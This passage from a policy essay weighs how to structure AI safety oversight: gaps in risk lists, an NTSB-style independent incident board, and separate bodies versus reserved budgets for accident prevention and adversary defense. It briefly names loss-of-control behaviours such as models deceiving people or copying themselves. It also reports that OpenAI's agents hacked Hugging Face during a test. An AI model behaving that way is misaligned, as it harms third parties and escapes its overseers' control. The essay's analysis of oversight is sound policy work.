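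The list omits ordinary malfunctions and some societal harms, including large-scale discrimination, which was in the first draft from November 2024. Companies must still look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights and public health, but they have more freedom to decide that such a risk does not apply to their model. The code defines loss of control broadly, but its examples are mostly things a model might do, such as deceiving people or copying itself, with little about people gradually coming to depend on AI.

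The US list of dangerous germs and the homeland security planners' 15 scenarios had similar gaps. An AI institute could reduce the problem by reviewing its list of risks every year and publishing the number of tests and staff for each one, even when that number is zero, so that readers can see if a listed risk is getting no attention.

### Investigators with no program to defend

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not regulate anyone. Congress created it in 1967 and made it fully independent in the 1970s because an investigator may have to criticize the Department of Transportation. The board can demand documents and testimony, and it publishes its findings and recommendations. It cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, but the department has to answer them within 90 days. Parties to a lawsuit for damages cannot use the board's reports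 as evidence, so its investigators can concentrate on causes instead of who should pay.

The board also handles cases that could be either accidents or attacks. In July 1996, TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people aboard. The FBI spent 16 months looking for signs of a bomb or missile while the NTSB examined the wreckage for mechanical causes, and the two agencies often clashed. The NTSB concluded in 2000 that fuel vapor had exploded in a tank, most likely because of a short circuit. If the FBI had investigated alone, it might have closed the case after ruling out a crime, without learning how to make fuel tanks safer.

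Congress then clarified that the NTSB leads the investigation unless the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, finds that someone may have caused the crash deliberately. In that case the FBI takes over, and the NTSB can still help.

In 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of a similar body for computers, the Cyber Safety Review Board. It brought together officials and experts from private companies, and published three reports. In one, from 2024, the board described how hackers linked to China had read US officials' email through Microsoft's systems, and concluded that Microsoft could have prevented it. This was unusually direct criticism of one of the government's largest suppliers.

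The review board had much weaker protection than the NTSB. It existed by executive order within the Department of Homeland Security, could not compel companies to provide evidence, and had members with other jobs. In January 2025 the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board. The department said it wanted to stop misusing resources and to prioritize national security, although the board was then investigating the Chinese break-ins at US telecom companies, one of the most serious foreign spying operations in years.

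A founding law gives only partial protection. In May 2025 President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, who sued to get his position back. But the NTSB kept its staff and powers and continued to investigate accidents.

AI companies and institutes now have incidents that would suit this kind of investigator. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it looked like an attack to the victim but began as a test that went wrong. An institute that had tested the agents earlier might not want to find that it had missed something, and it should not be the only investigator of an accident in its own tests. A separate board could also follow the NTSB's rule of treating an incident as an accident until there is evidence that someone caused it deliberately. But the board would need access to models and company records, and because it would examine failures only after they happened,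 it could not replace tests for dangers that have yet to cause harm.

### Two bodies with a link, or one with reserved money?

A government that wants to protect both missions year-round has two main choices. It can give accident prevention and adversary defense to separate bodies and require them to cooperate, as Britain does for laboratories. Or it can keep one body, reserve part of the budget for each mission, and publish what the body spends on each.

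In the earlier example, two agencies each spend 20 of their budget of 50 on test equipment. A merged agency buys the equipment once, and its leaders again give adversary defense three times as much weight as accident prevention.

| Design | Equipment | Accident prevention | Adversary defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate bodies | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| One body, no reserved money | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| One body, 30 reserved for accidents | 20 | 30 | 50 |

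With 30 reserved, accident prevention gets as much as it would in its own agency, and adversary defense gets 20 more. This gain comes entirely from sharing the equipment, so there would be no savings to divide if the two missions had nothing in common.

In AI, the expensive input that both missions share is often people, because few specialists know how to draw out a frontier model's full abilities. Two bodies would compete for the same candidates, and companies would have to give both access to unreleased models. Requiring access for a second body is a real drawback when OpenAI and Anthropic are already considering whether to withhold models from one institute.

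Separate bodies also create gaps between their responsibilities. The US has moved partway toward separate bodies, and neither the NSA nor the center has been told to test for loss of control. A formal link between them would need more than meetings, such as a public list that assigns every risk to one body and a rule for who acts first when the cause of an incident is unclear.

Despite these drawbacks, a separate body can publish a warning that the head of a merged agency would rather withhold, and its leaders cannot quickly move its staff to the other mission. Politicians can still cut its budget, and they can do so more easily to a small accident agency than to a popular security one.

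Reserved money has its own weaknesses. If attacks surge and the accident team can make good use of only 15 of its 30 units, the other 15 are tied up where they do less good. A temporary waiver, like the 90-day one in section 888, would allow some flexibility, provided the agency had to explain each use in public. Managers may also treat the reserved minimum as a maximum.

Managers could also meet a spending target by relabeling work. A hacking test that also reveals an agent acting without permission could count toward either mission. The Coast Guard estimates its spending on each mission by multiplying the hours each ship and aircraft operates by its hourly running cost, and it uses staff surveys for work that involves neither. An AI institute could do the same with staff time and computing costs, and put shared work in a separate category so that managers couldn't count all of it toward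 one mission.

Publishing the figures does not guarantee balance. The Coast Guard's budget requests showed 49.6 percent of fiscal year 2016 spending going to its six non-homeland security missions, but a few years later it moved fisheries patrols to migrant work. The figures still allowed GAO to measure the shift and tell Congress what had been lost.

Both designs are harder for a small institute to afford. At $5 million a team, as in the earlier example, reserving money for one loss-of-control team would take a third of the US center's budget but less than 6 percent of the UK institute's. Splitting the US center in two would be harder still, since each half could afford only one team and part of another. The center would need more money before either design could protect much.
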